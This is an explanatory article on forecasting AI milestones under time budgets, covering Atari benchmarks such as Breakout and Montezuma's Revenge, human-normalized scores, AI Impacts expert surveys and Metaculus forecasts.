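# Forecasting when AI matches humans within a fixed time budget

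## What a time budget is and how human level is scored

Many forecasts of AI progress predict the year in which a machine will do a task as well as a human. Some add a time budget, a limit on how much time the machine and the human each get. A forecaster might ask when an AI system will play an unfamiliar video game as well as someone who started playing it half an hour ago, or when one will solve three mathematical olympiad problems in the four and a half hours that contestants have. Many early cases come from video games, because games record scores automatically and researchers can measure exactly how long anyone has played.

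Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, shows how much the time limit matters. The player slides a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks, and scores for the bricks the ball removes. A forecaster can ask when an AI will score 30 points, however long it practises, which is a fixed score target. Or the forecaster can ask when an AI with two hours of practice will do as well as a person with two hours of practice, which is a time-limited target. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) lists 30.5 points as the human score, so the human standard is about the same in both questions. DQN, the system that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built at Google DeepMind (*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, 2015), beat its human tester by a wide margin after roughly 926 hours of play. SPR, a later system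 designed to learn from little experience, scored 17.1 after just under two hours.

The survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers a similar pair of questions. One was when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, and the other was when it would outperform novices on half of them after only 20 minutes of play. The questions also differ in the opponent and the number of games, so the gap between the two answers does not isolate the effect of the time limit.

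### Practice, work and the length of a test game

"Human level within 20 minutes" is ambiguous. It could mean 20 minutes of practice followed by a separate test, or 20 minutes to do the job after any amount of preparation. It could even mean a test game that stops at minute 20.

A learning budget limits practice before the measurement, such as half an hour with a new video game. A working budget limits a single attempt at the task, regardless of earlier practice. For example, an olympiad contestant has a working budget of four and a half hours, which doesn't include years of training.

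The cap on a test game is a different kind of time limit. Mnih and colleagues stopped every test game after five minutes at most. A player cannot spend those five minutes thinking harder about one position, because the console keeps producing 60 images a second. The cap only determines when scoring stops. In a game that a good player can keep going forever, it also limits the highest possible score, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) marks some games in its score tables as "infinite gameplay".

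It can also be unclear where practice begins. DQN started every game from nothing, while a person comes to Breakout already knowing how balls bounce. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a DQN network trained for one game could not play another well. Schwarzer and colleagues first trained a network on 3 million steps of recorded play from the same game, without using the scores, and then let it practise for 100,000 steps. It reached 42.8 at Breakout, above the human 30.5. The recordings come to about 56 hours of play, so whether this result meets a two-hour target depends on whether they count as practice. A forecasting question that doesn't specify this will be hard to settle.

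### How a machine learns a game

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the learner (the "agent") receives an observation, here the picture on the screen. It picks an action, here a joystick move or a button press, and receives a reward, here the change in score. Training then adjusts the agent towards actions that bring in more reward over the rest of the game, with later rewards weighing less. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the quantity to maximise is

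*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99. A reward 100 steps away, a little under seven seconds of play, then counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate, for each possible action, the total future reward that would follow. At first the agent moves entirely at random, and over the first million frames the share of random moves falls to 10%. DQN also stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it, so one second of play can be used in many rounds of learning. This matters for any time budget because two agents can play for the same length of time but do very different amounts of learning from it.

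### Four things to count

One clock is enough to measure a person's time budget, because two hours of play take two hours and thumb speed limits the number of button presses. For a machine, game time, wall-clock time, the number of actions and the amount of computation can vary separately. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which compares human learning with that of neural networks, notes in a footnote that the time needed to compute DQN's training is distinct from the game time and can be longer.

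Training can also take far less time on the computer than passes in the game. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reports that a full DQN run of 200 million frames, or 926 hours of game time, takes 25 hours on one graphics card (GPU) with an already well-optimized program and 9 hours with the paper's own faster version.

A game can just as easily run slower than real time. Researchers run Atari games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and the emulator can wait while the agent computes its next move. Long, Blair and van Hoof (2022), in *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation*, compared systems that all had 100,000 steps of practice, or 1.85 hours of game time. SPR took 3.5 hours to complete them, longer than a person would. Their own system, NAIT, which looks up similar past screens instead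 of training a neural network, took 7.2 minutes. For all 57 games of the larger Atari collection, they list 0.11 hours for NAIT and 3,167 hours for an older system, SimPLe, though the ratio is rough because SimPLe's speed comes from another paper's measurements. All of these count as the same learning budget, even though SPR would have barely started under a ten-minute wall-clock limit.

Running copies of an agent in parallel also fits more play into each hour of real time. Long and colleagues mention that Agent57, a 2020 system, gathered its experience with 256 actors, which are instances of the agent playing at the same time. At normal game speed, they would play a combined 256 hours in one hour of real time.

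Counting actions instead of hours gives yet another result, because an agent can hold one action for longer. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) compares ordinary DQN with Compute DQN, a version that saves computation by skipping frames. Both made 40 million decisions and 10 million learning updates. Compute DQN averaged 233% of the human score, against 189% for ordinary DQN, but it also had more game time because it skipped more frames between decisions. The comparison is therefore fair in actions and computation but not in hours, and it doesn't show how much the extra play contributed.

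Computation is the hardest of the four to match because it has no obvious human counterpart. Researchers tend to fix the amount of experience and report the computation alongside it. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) does this for three agents on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 Atari games. All three agents get the same number of steps, and a separate chart shows the GPU-hours.

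So a learning budget on Atari usually limits game time but allows as much computation per step as the machine can manage. This favors the machine, but there is a reason for it outside games. Schwarzer and colleagues note that real-world systems cannot run faster than real time and can be expensive to run in parallel. With a physical robot, wall-clock time and task time are nearly equal again, and experience becomes the scarce resource.

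### The human-normalized score

Atari games score on wildly different scales. A good result is a dozen points in Boxing and tens of thousands in Seaquest. To compare them, researchers rescale each game so that random play is 0 and the human reference is 1 (or 100%):

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Schwarzer and colleagues report Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play, 30.5 for the human and 17.1 for SPR. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human reference is 1, SPR scores (17.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 15.4 / 28.8, or about 0.53.

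"Half of the way" refers to points, which are a loose guide to skill. In Pong, the result is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Random play gets −20.7, the human 14.6 and SPR −5.9, so the formula gives SPR 0.42 even though it loses its average match by about six points. A match ends when one side has 21 points, so even a perfect 21–0 win scores only 1.18. In Boxing, where the human reference is 12.1 and random play gets 0.1, SPR's 35.8 points give it a score of almost 3. In Private Eye, where the human got 69,571 points, SPR's 124 points give it 0.001. Because scores vary so much between games, the summary for a whole set of games depends heavily on how one averages them.

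*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses this scale, dividing by the gap between human and random scores to compare results across the 26 games.

### Where the human reference comes from

The DQN paper by Mnih and colleagues introduced the practice of setting 100% at a professional games tester's score. Its methods section describes a single tester, though later work often refers to "testers". The tester practised each game for around two hours, then played about 20 test games of at most five minutes each, and the average over those games is the human score. Human and machine used the same emulator at 60 frames a second, with the sound off, and the tester could not pause, save or reload.

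DQN played each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, from varied starting conditions and with 5% of its moves random. The zero point was the score of a random player that picked a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. The researchers also tried 60 actions a second, which changed DQN's normalized score by more than 5% in only six games, all ones where DQN was well ahead of the human tester.

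A "two-hour" human score may reflect somewhat more than two hours of experience, because the tester presumably went on learning during the twenty test games. At up to five minutes each, those games add up to as much as 100 minutes, nearly as long as the practice itself. Forecasts that use this reference also depend on where human level is set. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of the human score as comparable, and DQN exceeded that level in 29 of 49 games, or 59%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* told its respondents that DQN outperformed professional testers in 47% of games, which applies a stricter standard because DQN had to beat the human score.

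The larger asymmetry is in practice time. DQN had about 926 hours per game, about 460 times the tester's two hours. The tester's score after two hours of practice set the target, but DQN was not held to the same time limit, so the "human-level control" in the paper's title is a fixed score target in the sense used here. Critics have since disputed whether a tester with two hours of practice is a high enough standard for claims of superhuman play. The short practice is useful for a time-limited target because it provides a human result with a known learning budget.

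### Frames, steps and hours

A frame is one screen image. Atari agents usually choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so one step (a single decision) covers four frames. At 60 frames a second, an agent takes 15 steps a second, or 54,000 an hour.

| Game time | Steps | Frames | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 18,000 | Cap on a test game in the DQN paper |
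| 20 minutes | 18,000 | 72,000 | Practice in the survey question on novices |
| 30 minutes | 27,000 | 108,000 | Half an hour with a new game |
| 1.85 hours | 100,000 | 400,000 | Atari 100k |
| 2 hours | 108,000 | 432,000 | The human tester's practice |
| 100 hours | 5.4 million | 21.6 million | A long learning budget |
| About 926 hours | 50 million | 200 million | DQN's training on one game |

Atari 100k gives a machine about nine minutes less play time than the human tester had, and Schwarzer and colleagues call the two budgets roughly equivalent.

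Papers often use "step" and "frame" carelessly. Mnih and colleagues write that they trained DQN for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience, but 50 million frames last less than ten days. The 38 days match 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which is the figure *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* gives for the same experiments. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a newer learning method, describes the Atari 100k allowance in one sentence as both 100,000 time steps and 400,000 time steps "in the original environment". A forecaster who confuses the units will be wrong by a factor of four. For example, a limit of 18,000 steps gives the agent 20 minutes of practice, but a limit of 18,000 frames gives it only five.

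## Expert surveys on games learned in minutes, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016, and some of its questions are early examples of time-limited targets. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the first round. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before gave their estimates. Among other things, they said when AI would manage 32 narrowly defined tasks, with each person seeing a random subset. Three of the tasks limit how much a system may practise a game, and a fourth has no such limit:

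- Beat human novices on half of Atari games after "only 20 minutes of training play time", with no game-specific knowledge.
- Play a computer game picked at random, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a human novice after less than 10 minutes of game time. The system may train on other games first.
- Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played in their lives.
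- Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge and as much practice as the system needs.

The Go budget is in games instead of minutes. For scale, the question included estimates that Lee Sedol, a Go champion, had played about 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played about a hundred million against itself. Meeting the target would mean learning from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo did.

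Respondents to the 20-minute Atari question also read that DQN already beat professional testers on nearly half the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. Novice scores on half the games are an easier standard, so the required performance was more or less within reach in 2016. The remaining challenge was to cut practice from about 926 hours a game to 20 minutes, a factor of nearly 2,800. This makes it an unusually direct question about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given performance.

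The wording limits the machine to 20 minutes of practice but doesn't specify how long the novices have played. It also leaves unclear whether a system may train on other Atari games beforehand, which the random-game question explicitly permits. "No game-specific knowledge" could allow such training or rule some of it out.

### "Feasible" and the two framings

Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible, not when a system would actually do it. AI Impacts defined a task as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get it done within a year. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would want to.

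This definition makes the forecasts harder to check. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible and probably was some months earlier, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible, because perhaps nobody tried. That is a real possibility for 20 minutes of Atari, since researchers who study learning from little experience mostly use Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps, or almost two hours of play.

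AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-years framing tends to produce later dates, sometimes much later, although a person with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years under fixed probabilities and within 34 years under fixed years.

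*Atari early* (Grace, 2020) reports that, for the all-Atari target in 2016, both versions of the question produced a 50% chance after ten years, but the later forecasts differed. People given fixed probabilities reached 90% after 15 years, while those given fixed years were only at 60% after 20. The two versions were answered by separate groups of only 19 and 20 people, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

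### What the 2016 respondents expected

The table shows two summaries of the 2016 answers, in years from the survey. The 10%, 50% and 90% columns show median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing alone. The last column shows the 50% date that Grace and colleagues published, which they calculated from both framings by averaging whole probability curves.

| Target | Respondents | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, averaged curves |
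|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, half of Atari games, 20 minutes | 33 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Professional testers, all Atari games, no limit | 38 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8.8 |
| Novice, random computer game, under 10 minutes | 44 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12.4 |
| Best Go players, same number of games | 42 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 17.6 |

Respondents expected the 20-minute Atari target first on either summary. The averaged curves put it around the start of 2023, about two years before the unlimited all-Atari target. The unlimited target has stronger opponents and covers every game rather than half of them, so one very hard game is enough to delay it. It includes games such as Frostbite that DQN had failed at because they require planning. The two-year gap therefore doesn't show that respondents thought a time limit made the task easier.

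The random-game target has a shorter time budget than the 20-minute target and the same kind of opponent, but its averaged date is almost six years later. Most of the difference is probably because "a randomly selected computer game" covers much more than the games on a 1970s console with a joystick and one button, and because the system has to play whichever game comes up. The averaged date for Go, where the standard is the best players in the world, is later still.

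The surveys don't show a general tendency for experts to expect time-limited targets earlier or later than unlimited ones. No two questions differ only in their time limit. AI Impacts could have isolated the effect of the limit by asking one group when AI would beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and another group when it would do so after any amount of practice.

### How averaging changes a date

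In the table, the 50% date for Go is late 2024 by the medians and about the start of 2034 by the averaged curves. The medians place the Go target before the all-Atari one, while the averaged curves place it almost nine years after. Part of the difference arises because the medians leave out the fixed-years answers, and the rest comes from how the two methods combine differing forecasts.

Grace and colleagues first turn each respondent's three answers into a smooth curve. They use a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale θ, and pick the values that best fit the three points. Write *G*(*t*; *k*, θ) for the resulting probability that the task is feasible within *t* years. They then average all *n* curves, year by year:

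*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*G*(*t*; *k*₁, θ₁) + … + *G*(*t*; *k*ₙ, θₙ)]

The published date is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combine answers differently for a survey they ran mainly in autumn 2019. They fit the same kind of curve to each person's answers, then draw a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They chose this method partly because earlier research had found it more accurate and partly because a few extreme answers affect it less.

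The median answer and the averaged curve can give different dates. Suppose three respondents put their 50% dates at 3, 5 and 40 years, and each has the simplest gamma curve (shape 1), so the chance of success within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is that person's 50% date. The median answer is 5 years. The method of Zhang and colleagues also gives 5, because all three curves have the same shape. The average of the three curves reaches 50% only after about 6.7 years, when the individual chances are roughly 79%, 60% and 11%. If the third person had answered 400 years, the median would still be 5, but the averaged curve would reach 50% at about 7.7 years. A minority who expect a very long wait can therefore delay the published date. This seems to have happened with Go, where the median answer for a 90% chance was 19.5 years.

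With real answers, changing the method of analysis can move the date in either direction. Grace and colleagues give 2049 as the date by which the 2016 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling book, while Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the same survey. The likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues used their own method, as they did when they reanalysed the survey's answers on machines outperforming humans at every task. There, their method moves the date slightly earlier, from 2061 to 2058.

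The change between surveys depends on which paper the dates come from. Zhang and colleagues report that the bestseller date fell by 25 years between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, from 2059 to 2034. Taking the 2016 date from Grace and colleagues instead gives a drop of only 15 years. The respondents also change between surveys. Zhang and colleagues based their main forecasts on 296 new respondents and could match only 49 people to their own answers from 2016. Those 49 moved their forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

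### How the dates moved in later rounds

AI Impacts asked about the 32 tasks again in 2022, when 738 people responded to the survey as a whole, and in October 2023, when 2,778 did. The larger samples made the answers on single tasks much more robust. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports around 250 estimates per task, compared with 33 for the 20-minute target in 2016.

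The later rounds show the dates for particular games as points on charts, so we can't tabulate exact 10%, 50% and 90% medians as we did for 2016. The 2023 respondents put the four targets in the same order as the averaged curves of 2016: 20 minutes of Atari, then all Atari games, then a random game, then Go. They gave all four at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, by autumn 2033.

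The 20-minute date moved later, from around the start of 2023 in the 2016 survey to some time after October 2023 in the 2023 survey. The method accounts for some of this shift, because a gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and therefore can't represent a task that is already feasible. Respondents with the fixed-years questions who believed that labs could already do the task could express this only by giving a probability near 100% for ten years out. Even so, a large share of respondents must have believed it was still some way off. The date for Go did not move later, since ten years from October 2023 is no later than the date forecast in 2016.

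The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, of 18 tasks from 2016, the predicted dates for 15 moved later and those for 3 moved earlier. The main chart in the 2016 paper also has 18 tasks. It includes all-Atari and Go but leaves out the 20-minute and random-game targets, so the journal version's count probably doesn't cover those two.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their forecasts for games moved much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the average time until a 50% chance of reaching each target in the two surveys, leaving out the most extreme answers. The time fell by 1.6 years for 20 minutes of Atari, 2.4 years for a random game and about 1.6 years for Go, and rose by 0.4 years for all Atari games. None of these changes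 is statistically distinguishable from zero. More than a year passed between the surveys, so the time would have fallen by more than a year even if the forecast dates had not changed.

The 50% dates for all Atari games differed by 4.5 years between people from the two original conferences and people from the four venues added in 2023. This was the largest gap for any task, compared with about seven weeks for the 20-minute target. It may be because many respondents in 2023 thought the all-Atari target had already been met and others did not, in which case they were answering rather different questions.

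AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. Its headline for the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, describes expectations for advanced AI as a whole and can't be applied to any particular game.

### Did Agent57 settle the all-Atari target?

In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57, a system with no limit on its practice, had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari collection. Grace argued on 1 April 2020 that this was probably enough to settle the all-Atari question. If so, the milestone came early, since the median respondent in 2016 had given it only a 10% chance of happening by 2021.

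Her case depends on three readings of the question, the first of which concerns the phrase "professional game testers". The baseline for 49 of the games was the score of DQN's human tester, and Grace assumed the baselines for the rest met a similar standard. She noted that this tester had only about two hours of practice and that higher scores for some games are easy to find online. This weakens any claim about the best human players, but the question is only about testers.

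She was less sure about "no game-specific knowledge", and thought that Agent57 qualified under the likely meanings of the phrase.

The hardest part is "all Atari games", because there are hundreds of them and Agent57 played 57. Grace's answer is based on how researchers chose those games. They started from 381 games on a Wikipedia list, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in the emulator, and drew 50 of those at random. If a system can play a random sample well, it can probably play most of the rest too. The definition of "feasible" also helps, since it gives a lab a year to fix whatever failed. But researchers had been improving their methods on these same games for eight years, so the methods may work less well on the others. The question also covers every Atari game, and a sample of 57 can't rule out a few very hard ones among the hundreds.

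Grace concluded that the task was more likely feasible than not, and recommended waiting a few weeks in case someone found a problem. AI Impacts kept the question in the later surveys, as it did every task from 2016, whether or not it considered the task achieved. By 2023 it had made one small edit, changing the 2016 statement that games like Frostbite "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks to "initially posed problems".

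### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

A February 2023 retrospective reached the opposite verdict on the "all Atari games" target. It counted 10 of the 32 tasks as met, none of them among the four game targets. Its author described the judgments as somewhat subjective and gave a range of 7 to 15 tasks. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, he compared respondents' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what systems had publicly achieved by early 2023, six and a half years after it.

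He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²]

Lower scores are better, with perfect foresight scoring 0 and answering 50% to everything scoring 0.25. The 2016 medians scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. According to the retrospective, these scores suggest that the respondents were fairly accurate about the overall speed of progress and had some idea of which tasks would come first, though progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in text and coding.

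That reading is a bit generous. Someone who knew in advance only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be met could have answered 31% to every question and scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts. But the crude scoring method may have made the experts look worse. It rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, so a task halfway between its 10% date and its 50% date counted as a 10% forecast.

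The score depends heavily on the rounding and the verdicts, as the two Atari targets show. The experts' forecast for all-Atari was 10% within 5 years and 50% within 10 years, so the calculation used 10%. Counted as not met, the target adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Counted as met, as Grace judged it, the target would add (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the overall score would worsen from 0.21 to about 0.24. This disagreement about the meaning of "all Atari games" would remove most of the experts' advantage over answering 50% to everything.

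The 20-minute target had its 50% date at 5 years, so it entered the Brier score as a 50% forecast. The retrospective marked the target as not met, but a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the target is met, so the score doesn't show how well the experts forecast it.

### What would settle the 20-minute target

A convincing test would fix its list of games in advance, using either the standard 57 Atari games or a random draw from the wider Atari catalogue. A random draw would also address the concern that methods are tuned to familiar games. The system would practise each game for 20 minutes, or 18,000 steps, then stop learning and play separate test games. Researchers would repeat this from several random starts, because luck greatly affects the results of such short training. To succeed, the system would have to beat the novices on at least half of the list.

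The usual Atari comparisons are mainly missing human novices. The standard human reference, DQN's professional tester, had about six times as much practice as the machine. An agent that beat this tester on half the games after 20 minutes would almost certainly satisfy the survey question, since novices should do worse than the tester. An agent that fell short of the tester might still beat novices, but confirming this would require testing some. These novices should never have played the game in question, and their scores should be recorded both at the start and after 20 minutes of practice, because the survey wording fits either comparison.

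Results from Atari 100k can't directly substitute for this, because 100,000 steps are more than five times the permitted practice. The learning curves behind those results could help if they include scores at 18,000 steps. Those scores would probably understate what is possible, though, because researchers tune the systems for the best result at 100,000 steps, and an agent with a shorter budget should stop exploring sooner.

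Before running the test, the testers need to decide what prior training to allow. A system that starts with no training clearly has no game-specific knowledge. One trained on other Atari games plausibly has none either, and is more like a person who has played games before. One that has seen recordings of the test games, or read strategy guides for them, has the knowledge that the question excludes. A language model trained on much of the web would probably have this knowledge of famous games like Breakout, unless the testers used altered or unpublished games.

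A success under these conditions would settle the question as AI Impacts wrote it, but a failure would settle it only if one of the best-resourced labs had spent about a year trying. Otherwise, such a lab might still have been able to do it.

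## Montezuma's Revenge on forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate. The AI Impacts surveys asked when a task would become feasible, but a Metaculus question about a milestone normally stays open until someone reaches it and makes the result public.

Since 2017 the site has hosted at least five questions that depend on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The oldest is about "competency" in the game. Two are about the highest score by a given date, with no limit on practice. The other two limit practice to 30 minutes and 100 hours, respectively.

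In the game, the player steers an explorer through rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls, collecting keys. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Stanley and Clune (2018) report that the first level has 24 rooms and that ordinary reinforcement learning usually fails to get out of the first room.

### Why trial and error fails

An agent earns nothing in Montezuma's Revenge until it has done a long series of things right. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) splits the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that random moves carry the agent through each part, then

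*p*(key) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Suppose each of the five parts succeeds one time in ten. The agent then reaches the key once in 100,000 attempts on average, which at ten seconds an attempt means about 278 hours of play before the first reward. Half an hour of practice would allow 180 attempts, and 100 hours would allow 36,000. A sixth part of the same difficulty would make the wait ten times longer, which is why OpenAI describes the time needed as growing exponentially with the length of the required sequence.

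DQN stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, but this doesn't help much here. Until the agent has found the key once by chance, its memory contains no reward to learn from.

### Three ways around the missing reward

Random network distillation, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2018, rewards the agent for seeing something new. It uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen *s* into a list of numbers, *f*(*s*). The other learns to predict those numbers, and its prediction is *g*(*s*). The prediction is poor for unfamiliar screens and improves as the agent sees them again, so the error can serve as a bonus:

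training reward = game reward + β × ‖*g*(*s*) − *f*(*s*)‖²

where β sets how much novelty counts. The agent now has a reason to leave the first room before it has scored anything.

Stanley and Clune give the best average score before their own work as 11,347, with a maximum of 17,500. The record-holding system explored 22 rooms on average and finished the first level in one of ten tries. Stanley and Clune suspect that novelty bonuses can cause an agent to leave areas partly explored. An agent between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then drift into the eastern one and explore all of it. By then the bonus for the first half of the western maze has worn off, so nothing draws the agent back to where it stopped.

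OpenAI's other approach that year avoids most of the exploration by learning backwards from a recording of a human game. Training starts near the end of the recording, for example with the agent right in front of the key. Once the agent matches or beats the human's score on the rest of the game in at least 20% of attempts, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier. It repeats this until the agent plays from the beginning without the recording. With the round numbers used above, the agent faces five problems that each take about ten tries, rather than one that takes 100,000. The agent needs more tries than that to learn each part reliably, but the total grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

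The resulting agent scored 74,500. Much of that score depended on the game behaving as it had in training. When OpenAI made the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, a standard test called "sticky actions", the average fell to about 10,000. Some training runs failed altogether. The researchers also could not find settings that worked for the full recordings of two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

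Go-Explore, the system of Stanley and Clune, needs no human recording. It keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached and the moves that led to each one. It then repeats a loop:

- Pick a situation from the archive and return to it.
- Explore from there with random moves.
- Add any new situations to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is better.

The basic version of Go-Explore compares shrunken copies of the screen to decide which situations count as different. This phase uses no neural network. Afterwards, a network learns to play from the best routes by the same backwards method OpenAI used, but with Go-Explore's own routes instead of the human recording.

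The basic version averaged 35,410 points, slightly above the 34,900 that Stanley and Clune give for human experts. A second version, which also used the explorer's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, averaged 469,209. Its best games passed two million points, against a human record of 1,219,200. A video of the record game runs for 53 minutes at four times normal speed, so the game took about three and a half hours.

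Both teams aimed for a high score and did not limit practice, so they gave no number of practice hours with their headline scores. Both methods also load saved positions from the middle of the game, which DQN's human tester was not allowed to do. This matters for any time budget because, according to Stanley and Clune, loading a position instead of replaying the route to it let Go-Explore solve the first level 45 times faster.

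### Forecasts without a time limit

Metaculus opened its first question on the game, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge* (2017), a year before these results. The question's 90 forecasters last estimated that an AI would achieve this in June 2019. Forecasting closed on 16 August 2018, six weeks after OpenAI announced its score of 74,500 points.

The archived copy of the question doesn't define "competency" or give an outcome, and whether June 2019 was a good forecast depends on that definition. If competency means matching human experts from the screen alone, Go-Explore achieved it in November 2018, seven months early. Those results don't settle whether the forecast was good if the agent must also do this with sticky actions, or without loading saved positions.

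The two questions on the highest score are clearer. Both asked for the record of any machine-learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge", as of 14 January 2022 in Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* and as of 14 February 2023 in Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021).

| Record as of | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Chance given to more than 1.5 million | Outcome |
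|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2022 | 42 | 46,770 | 80,950 | 12.8% | about 43,800 |
| 14 February 2023 | 35 | 137,400 | 1,084,000 | 38.9% | 43,791 |

The median forecast was nearly twice the outcome on the first question and about 25 times the outcome on the second. The first forecast was better than its median suggests, because forecasters put a quarter of their probability at or below 46,770, which was close to the outcome. On the second question, even the lower quartile was three times the outcome.

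The lowest answer on the second question's scale was 43,800, so the record had probably reached that level by the time forecasting opened in February 2021. It didn't rise in the next two years. Forecasters may have been extrapolating from 2018, when scores jumped several times within months. But a score record with no time limit also depends on people continuing to work on it, and researchers had less reason to seek a higher score after Go-Explore had beaten the best human.

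The condition on domain knowledge also made a large difference. Without it, Go-Explore's average of 469,209, far above the outcome of both questions, would have counted. OpenAI's score of 74,500 was also higher than 43,791, so whoever settled the questions apparently either counted a human demonstration as domain knowledge or overlooked the result.

### Learning the game in under 30 minutes

On 31 January 2021, Metaculus opened *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, a question whose full title sets a limit of 30 minutes. DQN had about 1,850 times that much practice on each of its games.

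The archived copies show the title and the forecasts but not the full resolution criteria, so "learn to play" could mean leaving the first room, finishing the level or reaching a set score. The title also doesn't specify whether a system may have practised other games or read about this one, either of which would help a lot with a half-hour limit.

The forecast date mostly moved later between late 2024 and late 2025:

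| Copy of the question from | Median forecast | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27 July 2025 | 7–8 months |
| March 2025 | June 2025 | about 3 months |
| May 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 8–9 months |
| August 2025 | 28 February 2026 | 6–7 months |
| November 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 5–6 months |

Some of this movement is what we should expect from sensible forecasters. Suppose that someone expects a median wait of *m* months and thinks success is equally likely in every month that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of still waiting after *t* months is then 2^(−*t*/*m*). If *s* months pass without success, the chance of waiting another *t* months is

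2^(−(*s*+*t*)/*m*) / 2^(−*s*/*m*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

This is the same as at the start, so the median is still *m* months away and the forecast date moves one month later every month. That can happen without any bad news about AI. Between May and November 2025, the median moved only three months later while six months passed, so the expected wait became shorter.

Old forecasts probably also account for some of the movement. In the May 2025 copy, Metaculus put the lower quartile at 3 March 2025, more than two months in the past, so a quarter of the community's probability was on dates that had already passed without the question resolving. The December 2024 copy has the same problem, with a lower quartile of 4 August 2024.

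Removing the 25% of probability that the May forecast placed before 3 March 2025 moves the median to the date by which the original forecast reached 62.5%. The original forecast gave 50% by 29 January 2026 and 75% by 6 May 2027. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, the corrected median is in mid-September 2026, more than seven months later than the published one. On this estimate, users who updated their old forecasts would have pushed the date back even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

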